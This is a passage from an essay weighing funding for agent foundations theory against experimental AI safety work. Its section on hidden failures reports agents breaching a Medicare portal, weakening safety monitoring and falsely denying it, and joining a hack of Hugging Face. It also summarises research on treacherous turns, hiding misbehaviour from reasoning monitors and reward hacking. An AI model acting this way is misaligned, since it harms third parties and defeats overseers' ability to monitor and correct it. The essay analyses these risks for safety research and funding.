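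AI progress can be extraordinarily fast and still be continuous. Suppose AI passes through ten levels of capability on its way to becoming dangerous, and developers spend six months at each. If progress doubles in speed, they have only three months at each level but still see all ten, and iterative methods can cope if safety research speeds up too. If AI instead jumps from the fourth level to the ninth, nobody gets to study systems at levels five to eight, so iterative methods can't learn from them.

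For this reason, Shah and colleagues measure continuity against the inputs to progress, such as computing power and research effort, rather than calendar time. If AI does ten times as much research in a month, unusually fast progress that month would still count as continuous. They expect AI to also speed up safety research, since both kinds of research involve many of the same tasks, such as setting up experiments and preparing data. But a safety team may still have to wait for a company's managers to make a decision or a government to pass a law, and neither will necessarily happen faster.

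A chart of released models can make acceleration look like a jump. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 153 two months earlier. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates, from scores read off a graph, that a gain of this size had previously taken about six months. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The faster trend is clear when the chart includes unreleased models.

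Jumps and acceleration can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought both a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. A jump equal to a few months of progress is still small enough for developers to learn from the models before and after it.

So far developers have had warnings too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A gradual takeoff is supposed to provide warnings like this, while the danger is still low.

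Acceleration makes iterative methods more likely to run out of time, which raises p in the formula. But unless AI also speeds up theory, acceleration gives theorists less time to finish and developers less time to use their results. Funders should therefore not treat METR's finding as support for the hedge merely because it makes the future look more dangerous.

### Failures that stay hidden or cannot be undone

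Even if AI progress is gradual, trial and error works only if developers can see their errors and survive them. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, thought they usually would. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he accepted that a poor understanding of reasoning might expose developers to many unforeseen problems. But he expected some of those problems to show up early, as failures or difficulties in aligning weaker systems. Researchers could then trace them to a gap in theory and try to fill it. If Dewey is right, funders can wait for those failures before paying for much of the theory.

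Dewey did not think early failures were guaranteed to show what theory was missing, since they might be too rare, come too late, or have no clear connection to it. He relied on researchers already thinking about advanced AI to recognise the significance of these failures, and was unsure how others would respond. He also made an exception for what Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which a system with a goal its developers would not allow behaves well while they can still correct it and stops once they cannot. Dewey was fairly sure that some failures of this kind would not appear in earlier systems.

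Trial and error can make hidden flaws harder to suspect. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which developers can see 80, and each round of corrections removes 90% of the visible ones. After two rounds, about one visible flaw remains, along with all 20 hidden ones. The developers have seen flaws fall by 99%, but the true number has fallen by only 79%. This problem arises whenever people correct what they can observe and judge their success by the same observations.

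Soares replied to Dewey with an example of a mistake that was never hidden. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero, or "null", instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. A program that copies the text keeps going until it reaches the zero, and if it doesn't check how much space it has, it can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This small decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

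Soares's example shows that an early failure can reveal a mistake without making it easy to correct, because much may already depend on it. The example is less persuasive as an argument for theory. The alternative was already available in the 1970s, so the designers lacked foresight about how people would use their language, and it is not obvious that a theorem would have supplied it. AI companies also replace their models far more often than programmers replace a language, although they may keep the same training methods for years.

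Soares thought many serious flaws would simply stop a system from working, and he did not expect most to end in catastrophe. He thought one of the most likely ways for a careful project to fail was that its developers could easily tell their system was misaligned but could not work out how to align it in a reasonable time.

Some events of 2026 fit that description. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and according to *Information Age* the government did not hear of it until September. Later in October, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might only have been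 too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its work, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Dewey's forecast has held up fairly well so far. The failures appeared in systems too weak to cause a global disaster, and people noticed them. But the rest of the process he predicted has not followed. OpenAI could not explain why its agents had weakened its monitoring, so it could not say whether better theory would have prevented this. These two cases are also more worrying for iterative methods than the Medicare breach, because developers cannot correct failures they can no longer see.

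Experiments have meanwhile begun to show when good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that when older Claude models were trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, their own misbehaviour in a test made up of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved scores, but not results in separate audits. That gap is a mild, visible example of the hidden flaws in the sum above. It is also a success for iterative methods, because the researchers had a second measure, saw the difference and found a kind of training that worked better.

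The success may be limited. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Other work that Großmann collects suggests second measures can fail too. Baker and colleagues found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its misbehaviour. Kale and colleagues found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being watched.

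The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a more hopeful account in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), written early that year, before most of OpenAI's incidents. He thought that more capable models were also better aligned by several measures, but that alignment was not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. For example, developers had not solved dishonesty or "reward hacking", where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. He was most encouraged that models showed little sign of scheming or collusion, which meant developers could use some models to monitor others.

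Barak proposed more experiments with much more computing power, and did not believe that alignment was missing one clever idea. His worry about the pace is therefore no argument for agent foundations, because a funder who shares it should pay for whatever closes the gap fastest. The case for theory is stronger if models begin to scheme. Barak warned that their situational awareness would then make it hard even to measure how well aligned they were. Developers would need to judge from a system's structure or training, without relying on its behaviour, whether it had a reason to deceive them.

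Agent foundations research has not produced such a method. When Dewey asked which failures its topics addressed, MIRI's side replied that a basic understanding of reasoning should help with many failures at once, including a system's incentive to mislead its programmers. That may be true, but a funder would find it hard to check.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* questions the belief that only a fairly abstract advance, such as agent foundations, can make superhuman AI safe, because safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another until the result is good enough. Using AI models, it estimates that making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, of which only 500 to 1,200 went into the science of thermodynamics. But it acknowledges that engineers could not have done a good job without most of that science, and that AI safety may depend on a field nobody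 has developed yet.

### A new kind of AI

Some findings about language models would be of little use if AI were built on a different technology. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for instance, would not work on a system that does not reason in words. Supporters of agent foundations argue that their theorems should still apply, because the theorems concern reasoning and decisions in general.

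The theorems hold however an AI is built, but their usefulness depends more on the design. For example, the guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues proved do not assume neural networks or any other particular design, but they cover only reasoners whose probabilities satisfy the logical induction criterion. Someone who built a new kind of AI would have to show that it met this criterion, or came close enough for some of the guarantees to hold.

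Dewey, the Open Philanthropy reviewer who saw little application for AIXI, doubted that anyone could do this for a practical system. He called MIRI's approach "axiomatic" because it aimed to describe reasoning completely with rules chosen for their own appeal. He knew of no similar description that had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The ideal methods might need too much computation, and approximations to them might lose the properties that made them attractive. The concepts might also be the wrong ones. A neural network that predicts its next input could perhaps be described as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network worked or might fail.

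Soares thought Dewey was judging theory by a poor example. He argued that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose ideas have been useful in many kinds of machine. These examples show that general theory can outlast a technology, though Soares chose them from among the successes.

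Paul Christiano drew a more modest connection in the same discussion. He wrote that Solomonoff's predictor and logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning, and that the most promising ways of dealing with these problems would apply to both the ideal reasoners and machine learning. If he is right, a theorist studying an ideal reasoner can find a problem that will also appear in trained networks, and perhaps in whatever replaces them.

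Some practical research would also carry over to a new architecture. Shah and colleagues borrow methods from computer security that treat an AI system as an untrusted employee, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Developers could still use much of this approach, and they could also release the new system in stages and pay people to try to make it misbehave. So a funder should not count every change of technology as a complete loss for practical research.

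Shah and colleagues consider such a change unlikely for now because existing methods are still producing progress, the companies that use them have a large lead in money and expertise, and no alternative shows similar promise. They define the current approach broadly, as learning and search with growing amounts of computation and data, so a replacement for today's neural network designs might still fall within it. Much of Dewey's remaining hope for HRAD in 2017 was that advanced AI might not resemble the machine learning of the time. Neural networks have improved greatly since then, so the first very powerful systems are less likely to depart from that kind of machine learning. Later systems may be more likely to, because AI that speeds up research could also speed up the search for a replacement.

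### The assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan

Shah and colleagues name five assumptions about how AI will develop. They are a useful guide to what a hedge would have to cover.

| Assumption | What the plan does as a result | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current approach | Fits safety methods to today's training | A new approach would force a fundamental rethink; a halt in progress would reduce the danger |
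| AI will not stop at human level | Uses AI to help people oversee AI | People could manage with less help |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and 2030 is plausible | Favours methods that developers can apply at short notice | If it is certain to arrive late, slow research has time to finish |
| AI may greatly accelerate research | Expects AI to speed up safety work too | Developers have more time to react |
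| Capability will not make large jumps relative to its inputs | Tests and corrects the plan as AI improves | Earlier tests become a poor guide |

The plan has a dangerous gap only if its first or last assumption is wrong. If the others are wrong, safety work becomes easier or there is more time for it. So a hedge should cover a new approach to building AI and a large jump in capability. It might also cover the chance that the plan fails even if its assumptions hold, since Shah and colleagues call it a research agenda with many open problems.

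They left out foundational research because it could take many years, though they thought it might bring greater safety benefits. They also put off the problem of "goal drift". A system that learned a great deal while running might revise its basic concepts, and its goals might shift as a result, which could undo the effects of safety training. In 2025 they judged that models were not yet nearly good enough at this kind of learning. The danger resembles Soares's sharp left turn, but it could also develop gradually. Goal drift suits agent foundations better than most safety problems do, because it concerns what happens to an agent's goals when its understanding of the world changes.

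### Proofs that a guarantee is impossible

Theorists might also find that a guarantee developers hope for cannot exist. Großmann collects several such results. Some are proofs that a problem is "undecidable", meaning no program can solve every case of it.

Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no perfect detector of harmful programs can exist. If one did, someone could take any harmless program and add an instruction to do something harmful once it had finished. The detector would report harm exactly when the original program eventually stopped, which would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

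Agarwal (2026) showed that no general method can decide whether a system that can carry out any computation has a given alignment property on every possible input. For simpler neural networks, a method exists but may take impossibly long. He also showed that a finite number of tests cannot generally establish whether a system has the property when the possible inputs are unlimited. Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

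Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results. Programmers prove useful things about particular programs every day, although no method works for every program. A developer could build a system that is easier to check, or restrict the inputs it accepts. The theorems rule out a universal certificate of safety, which few developers are likely to be counting on. A proof would be much more useful if it showed that a specific method could not provide the assurance a company claimed under the conditions where it planned to use the method.

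MIRI's work on the stop button came close to this. It showed that a natural fix, a bonus for being suspended, left the system with no reason to protect the button. Such a result can save developers from relying on a fix that would have looked sound in ordinary tests. It is also easier to use than a new design, because developers only have to abandon a plan, though a company with a product to sell may resist. Some of these proofs also still hold if the technology changes. Agarwal's covers any system that can carry out arbitrary computations, including those not yet invented.

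An impossibility proof can also weaken the case for funding theory. Großmann criticises MIRI for arguing that AI development should stop until somebody solves alignment, because he doubts that anyone can solve it once and for all. If theorists proved that the kind of guarantee they sought could not exist for any useful system, a funder would have a clear reason to stop paying for that line of work. Adner and Levinthal thought research projects rarely gave funders such a reason.

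## Does spreading bets justify a share for theory?

A funder who cannot tell whether AI progress will be gradual could pay for some preparation for each possibility. According to the portfolio argument, a field should divide its resources among approaches that rest on different assumptions. A funder can accept this argument for agent foundations if it might still work when the assumptions behind the other approaches are wrong, even if it is not the best approach. But the argument does not determine how large theory's share should be, and in some cases it should be zero.

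### Krakovna's range of assumptions

Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that because nobody knew what design, algorithms or objectives advanced AI would have, some safety research would turn out to be useless. If different teams started from different assumptions, at least some of them were more likely to be right.

Krakovna's main example was the assumption that future AI will resemble today's. If it does, many safety problems and some of their solutions will carry over. A system that learns from rewards already finds unexpected ways to earn them, and a more general system of the same type would find cleverer ones. People who expect this similarity tend to favour experiments on current systems, while those who doubt it have more reason to work from first principles or look for other designs that would be safe. Krakovna thought that safety researchers in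 industry assumed more similarity than those at MIRI did. She added that experiments might teach general lessons even if future systems turned out to be different.

She called MIRI's research somewhat controversial but defended it because it relied on "a unique combination of assumptions that other groups are not exploring". She considered research worthwhile if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions.

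That standard is easy for agent foundations to meet, but it is just as easy for other neglected work. Krakovna also wanted more research on AI built from many separate modules, whereas MIRI studied a single unified agent. She wanted more abstract work on side effects, because she thought a formal definition would help researchers work out what to train systems to avoid. But she thought most research on reward hacking was already quite abstract and would benefit from more experiments. So a funder who accepts her argument might pay for theory other than MIRI's kind.

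The assumption of similarity has become more plausible since 2017. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) starts from the premise that future AI will be a scaled-up version of current models. It concludes that lessons from today's models will stay relevant, and that safety approaches that show no sign of working on them will probably not work later. Logical induction, which its inventors called impractical, would do badly by that test.

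### Why investors diversify

Krakovna warned against relying on a single approach. People who make this argument often compare research to investment. An investor buys shares in many companies so that no single failure can ruin her. She may accept a lower average return in exchange, because losing half her savings would hurt her more than gaining the same amount would help.

A funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe has no such reason to avoid risk. Suppose one grant is certain to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points. Another has a one-in-ten chance of lowering it by 10 points and otherwise does nothing. The risky grant lowers it by 1 point on average, so it is the better choice. That average already includes the nine-in-ten chance of failure, so penalising the grant for being risky would count that chance twice.

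Splitting the money does not automatically make success more likely. Suppose two independent approaches would each have a 30% chance of success with the whole budget, and only one needs to succeed. If half the budget gives each a 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27.75%, slightly below the 30% from funding only one. If half the budget gives each a 20% chance, that chance rises to 36%. The gain comes from diminishing returns, because the first half of the budget adds more to an approach's chance of success than the second half.

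Returns might also increase at first, since research is hard to do without colleagues. Agent foundations may be a small enough field for this to matter.

Another reason to divide the work is that people are good at different things. Suppose an average researcher does three times as much good in an hour of experiments as in an hour of theory. A mathematician who is average at experiments but five times as good as average at theory should still choose theory. Such differences are a reason for individuals to specialise and for the field to include both kinds of work.

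Supporting several approaches also shows which ones deserve more support. In the 2010s, many safety researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, because it looked like the most promising route to general AI. Fewer studied the kind of machine learning that led to language models. Companies later used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so the early work was not wasted, but studying a wider range of approaches would have better prepared researchers for the years in between.

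A funder who ranks ten approaches using uncertain estimates and picks the top one has probably overrated it, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. She can correct for this by moving all her estimates towards the average, and the least certain ones furthest. The approaches will then look more alike, which favours spreading the money if returns diminish. But the correction would also reduce a high estimate for agent foundations more than most, because so little evidence supports it.

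### Where the last unit should go

A funder should divide her money so that the last dollar spent on each approach does the same expected good. If the last dollar spent on theory does more than the last dollar spent on experiments, she should move money to theory until the gap closes. If even the first dollar spent on theory would do less than the last dollar spent on experiments, she should spend nothing on theory.

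Suppose there is a 90% chance that experiments can make AI safe and a 10% chance that only theory can. Whichever approach is needed, x units of funding give it a 1 − e^(−x) chance of success. One unit gives a 63% chance, two give 86% and three give 95%.

Returns follow roughly this curve when many small teams try independently for the same breakthrough, because an extra team helps only if all the others fail. A reply to *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, an essay on why alignment work should not wait, suggests that AI safety may fit this pattern. It would then be more like inventing public-key encryption, which a small team could do, than like landing a man on the Moon.

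If experiments get x units and theory gets y, the last units do equal good when

0.9e^(−x) = 0.1e^(−y), which means x − y = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

Experiments should therefore get 2.2 units more than theory. With a budget of 10 units, experiments get about 6.1 and theory gets 3.9. With a budget of 2 units, theory gets nothing, because every unit does more good in experiments.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a simpler rule in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said people who think about the future should divide their effort roughly in proportion to the probability of each scenario, with some extra for extreme consequences. In this example, theory would get 1 unit in 10, and the overall chance of success would be 96.3%, compared with 99.6% under the 6.1 to 3.9 split and 90% with no theory. Dividing the money in proportion to probability would be exactly right if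 returns were logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money achieved as much as the last.

The example favors theory by assuming that developers would use a successful theory and that it would solve the whole problem. The earlier formula used invented values for these two factors, u = 0.25 and d = 0.4, which would reduce theory's weight from 0.1 to 0.01. Theory would still get about 2.75 of the 10 units, but it would get nothing if the budget were below 4.5.

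Theory keeps so much because the budget of 10 units is large. Six units are enough to achieve nearly everything that experiments can, whereas actual experimental safety research is far from that point. Barak, for example, wants many more experiments with much more computing power. If it took five units of experiments to achieve what one does now, theory's share with the original weights would fall from 3.9 units to about 1.2. Someone arguing for a large share for theory should therefore explain why extra experiments would achieve little, as well as why theory might be needed.

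### Theories that are useless until finished

Rice and Manheim thought theory might help in several ways, some of which would bring benefits gradually as research advances. Partial results can provide incidental insights or clear up a confused concept. But a recipe for building a reliable agent may be useless until it is complete.

Suppose theory achieves nothing with less than 5 units of funding and everything it can with 5 or more. The other numbers stay the same, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a budget of 10 units.

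| Units for experiments | Units for theory | Chance of success if theory has smooth returns | Chance of success if theory needs 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| 6.1 | 3.9 | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

With a threshold, theory should get 5 of the 10 units. The split that was best with smooth returns is now the worst in the table, because the 3.9 units it moves from experiments to theory achieve nothing. If the whole budget is 5 units, theory should get none, since reaching the threshold would leave nothing for experiments. Theory's best allocation jumps from zero to 5 units when the budget reaches about 7.2 units.

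So a small, steady grant can be a mistake even when a large one would be a good investment. Half a theory may be worthless to the funder who paid for it, though it could be valuable to somebody who can finish it. If earlier funders have already paid for four of the five units, a funder with a budget of five should pay for the last one, even though she should have refused to fund all five herself. Her decision should depend on how much work remains, but theorists may sincerely believe they are four-fifths of the way there when they are not. Adner and Levinthal's warning about projects that nobody can prove have failed also applies here.

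In practice nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 units, each extra unit has the same chance of reaching it, and partial funding makes sense again. In that case, the first 4.5 units of the budget should go to experiments and the rest to theory. A pilot project too small to reach the threshold could also be worthwhile if it shows how far away the threshold is.

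Alignment may not have such thresholds. In a discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post about how to study the inner workings of AI models, one participant argued that nearly all progress comes from "marginalist" approaches, which improve things bit by bit. Another agreed, and thought they could greatly reduce the risk even though nothing was likely to "solve" alignment. A new paradigm might reduce the risk even more, or might waste a great deal of time. The *Conclusion* to an AI safety textbook's chapter on complex systems similarly advises against treating AI safety as "a mathematical puzzle that can be solved once and for all".

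If AI progress is gradual, theory and experiments are alternative ways to produce small improvements, and experiments have the better record so far. The distinctive reason to fund theory is that it might produce a result that no series of small improvements would reach. Such results are also the most likely to need a large investment before the work produces anything, so people who fund theory for this reason cannot assume that a cheap programme will be enough.

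Another argument for breadth, inspired by the study of complex systems, is that some of the factors safety depends on multiply instead of adding up, so neglecting one wastes the money spent on the others. Suppose a theory's effect is the money spent on developing it times the money spent on getting developers to use it. Splitting 10 units equally gives 5 × 5 = 25, a split of 9 and 1 gives 9, and spending all 10 on development gives nothing. This strengthens the earlier case for funding adoption as well as theory, but it is a reason to fund theory only if safety depends on theory, which the critics dispute.

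### What everyone else is funding

The rule about the last unit applies to the whole field, so a single donor would usually be making a mistake if she divided her own money according to the ideal split.

Suppose companies and large funders already spend 8 units on experiments and nothing on theory. A donor with 2 units should then give both to theory, even though she thinks experiments are nine times as likely to be what is needed. Her first dollar does over 300 times as much good in theory research as it would in experiments. If others were already spending 4 units on each, she should give both units to experiments.

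This count must include AI companies' own laboratories. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety research, because customers want models that do as they ask. Windows on Theory treats safety as another AI capability that becomes more critical as people use AI for more important things, but says it won't be solved on its own. Some of this spending should count only in part, because work that stops a chatbot from being rude may do little to stop a more capable system from deceiving its developers.

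Donors can misread a funding gap. An approach may have little money because informed people have looked at it and found it poor. Several donors may also notice the same gap and together give too much, or each may leave it to the others. When Kidd made his grant, he cited the move of large funders towards applied work. That move was useful evidence about where extra money would make the most difference, but it was not evidence that the research would succeed.

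Donors who spread their bets should also consider what future funders will support. Another reply to *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* gives a hypothetical case in which sudden and gradual takeoffs are equally likely, and a gradual one would provide enough warning to attract ten times as much money. In that case, today's donors should prepare for a sudden takeoff, because funders who are more reluctant to give will pay to prepare for a gradual one.

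This reasoning counts against funding agent foundations. If Lucassen is right, developers would have no time to use the theory in a sudden takeoff. In a gradual one, people with more money and better information could fund the research later. A donor who funds it now therefore needs to believe that it would take too long to postpone.

### Bets that fail together

Spreading bets reduces risk only if the bets fail in different circumstances. Suppose two approaches each have a 50% chance of success. If they always succeed or fail together, having both is no better than having one. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, that chance is 100%.

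The example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 assumed this last, most favourable relationship, in which theory is needed only where experiments cannot succeed. The real relationship is less favourable, because experiments and theory would both fail if a sudden jump left developers no time to act or if companies ignored the results, and both would do better in a long pause. Theory adds most in futures where experiments fail for reasons that don't affect theory, such as a switch to a new kind of AI that still gives researchers several years to adapt.

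Five agent foundations projects could amount to a single bet if they all assume that an exact theory of agency exists. If Rohin Shah is right that theories of rationality will stay inexact, all five will disappoint. A funder would get more protection by including some work that assumes only that clearer concepts help. Experiments have the same problem. If teams at rival companies all study language models and rely on reading the models' written reasoning, a change of architecture could undermine all their work.

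Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has a broader policy of "worldview diversification". It puts substantial resources behind each of several worldviews it finds plausible, even though they lead to different priorities. For example, someone who cares mainly about people alive today might support global health, while others give more weight to animals or future generations.

Spreading bets supports funding agent foundations less than it might seem to. People with different moral views disagree about what counts as good, so there may be no common scale for comparing the value of the last dollar spent on each cause. Supporters of theory and supporters of experiments, by contrast, mostly share the aim of making a catastrophe less likely and disagree about what works. A funder can deal with that disagreement by assigning probabilities and estimating returns. She might still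 sensibly reserve a share for theory if she distrusts her own probabilities so much that she wants protection against overconfidence, but she would need some other way to set its size.

### Hanson's dozen

Hanson doubted that people should put much effort into AI risk years in advance, but he told AI Impacts that the right amount is "not zero at any time", because people cannot judge when to work on a problem unless they are already thinking about it. He thought that "a dozen could be fine", or perhaps 100 people if the work was also valuable for other reasons, such as developing decision theory in directions that others had neglected. In his reply to *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Hanson said these few people should track the problem and tell everyone else if they saw signs of it coming soon.

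He wanted to keep the number low because people would know more later and the money could grow in the meantime. He asked his interviewers to imagine someone in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war. In his 2017 Overcoming Bias post *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he had argued that the main good reason for society to worry so early was "foom", a scenario in which a small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Without foom, he expected law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain AI much as they restrain companies and governments. He argued again for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on the same blog, where he wrote that detailed knowledge of how systems do concrete tasks had usually been the key to controlling them.

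Hanson told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast looks wrong now that AI systems do a large share of AI research, but his advice to wait for real systems can still hold. Those systems now exist, so by his reasoning it is time to put serious effort into making them safe. Since he thought useful preparation usually starts from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions, most of that effort should go to experiments. His minimum would then apply only to theory, as a small group that watches for problems experiments can't solve.

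Whether a dozen people are enough depends on what happens after they raise the alarm. In the discussion below *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, its author argues that a funder who saves her money will find plenty of other money available once the warning signs are clear. Qualified researchers will be scarce, and a researcher who stays out of the field today does not increase the supply later. Another participant compares the problem to inventing general relativity, where fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein. Ord's point about serial depth also applies, since even fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times sooner.

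If theory is like that, the people keeping watch also have to be able to do the research and train others, and they need to be working on it already. A dozen such people might be enough to preserve the field's knowledge and recognise a failure that calls for theory, but they might still be far too few to finish a theory in time.

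## What does theory cost in money and researchers?

Hanson's dozen is close to the number of people who already work on agent foundations. Nobody has an exact count, because they work independently or at a few tiny non-profits, but two surveys from 2025 give a rough one.

### About fifteen people

In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated the full-time staff of each AI safety organisation he could find. The active technical organisations had about 620 in September 2025. Only eight worked at agent foundations groups: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. MIRI used to have ten, but McAleese marks its research as having closed in 2024 and now lists it among the advocacy organisations.

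A count of organisations misses people who work alone, and commenters thought it missed many academics too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts the field by topic instead. Four of its entries cover agent foundations and the topics closest to it.

| Topic | Aim | Full-time researchers | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Clear definitions of agency, optimisation and similar ideas | No estimate | 8 |
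| Tiling agents | AI that can modify itself without losing its goals | 1–10 | 1 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of how minds form concepts, and when one mind's concepts translate into another's | 1–10 | 5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents, both human and artificial, and of what it means for two of them to be aligned | 3 | 3 |

Some names appear twice, so the table covers 15 different people, some of whom may work part-time. The lists are also incomplete. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and a reader found invented paper titles in an unrelated entry. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put Alex Altair's group, now Dovetail, at 1 to 10 people, and the group then corrected this to an average of 2 for that year. A reasonable guess for the whole field is 10 to 25 full-time researchers, with 15 as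 a working figure.

By the same review's estimates, 100 to 200 people are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, and more than 500 work on making models behave better by adjusting them after their main training.

### Who pays for theory

Several funders now support theoretical work on AI safety, but most of their money goes to kinds of theory other than agent foundations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its total funding reached £27 million (roughly $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That is about three times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment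 project* estimates at about $12 million.

None of the three projects that UK AISI highlighted as examples is agent foundations. One is an AI system designed to have as little agency as possible, another applies the economics of incentives to AI, and the third is a training algorithm with more predictable results. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of problems the fund wanted people to work on, is mostly about why neural networks learn what they do. But one problem comes from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning-theoretic agenda. The task is to find a replacement for Solomonoff's ideal predictor that a real computer could run in a reasonable time, and to prove how well an agent using it would learn and plan. So AISI was open to agent foundations if the theorems could apply to real hardware.

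The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. It follows an approach in which an AI system produces something limited, such as a piece of code or a controller for a machine, along with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a formal specification. This is theory, but it does not require a general account of agency. It shares one problem with agent foundations, since a guarantee about a formal model is useful only if the model's concepts match the real world.

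The 2025 review names funders for only one of the four topics in the table, the learning-theoretic agenda. They are ARIA, AISI, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The people working on the other three presumably have some income, but the review lists no large funder for them.

Universities do some related work. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists a $500,000 grant for 2021 to 2025 to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The laboratory studies the decision theory and game theory that AI systems would need to cooperate, which overlaps with MIRI's old interest in programs that play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves.

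Public money for theory may not last. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of Alignment Project grants (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). UK AISI now says on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### The price of a researcher-year

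The Alignment Project's 60 grants total £27 million, an average of £450,000, or about $600,000. If the average grant pays two people for 18 months, a researcher-year costs about $200,000. The cost rises to $300,000 if the grant covers only two researcher-years and falls to $150,000 if it covers four.

A second estimate comes from Coefficient Giving, which expects to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff member lukeprog (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and fund "dozens or hundreds" of people. $30 million is $300,000 each for 100 people, or $150,000 each for 200.

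Theorists should be at the lower end of this range, since they need few engineers and little computing power. Academic theory can be cheaper still. Conitzer's grant comes to between $100,000 and $125,000 a year, but McAleese counts eight people in Conitzer's group, so most of their salaries must come from other sources.

At $200,000 each, 15 researchers cost $3 million a year. The total is $1.5 million using the low estimates of headcount and cost per researcher, and $7.5 million using the high ones. The $3 million estimate is 0.3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI this year, and the highest is less than 1%. A funder could double the field for the cost of about five average Alignment Project grants a year.

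McAleese counts about 1,100 people in AI safety, including those in policy and advocacy, which Coefficient Giving's billion also has to cover. Theory's fifteen researchers are 1.4% of that total. That share is small, but it is more than four times theory's share of the money, and people are harder to replace than money.

### Manheim's case that the alternative is worth little

The cost that matters to a funder is opportunity cost, or what the same money and researchers would have achieved in their best alternative use. David Manheim, who helped to classify the arguments for HRAD, argued in 2023 that this cost was low for foundational research. He thought work on the safety of language models was not so short of money that funds would be better spent there. He also thought some of the people likely to do mathematical safety research were less suited to machine learning, where they might otherwise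 do more good.

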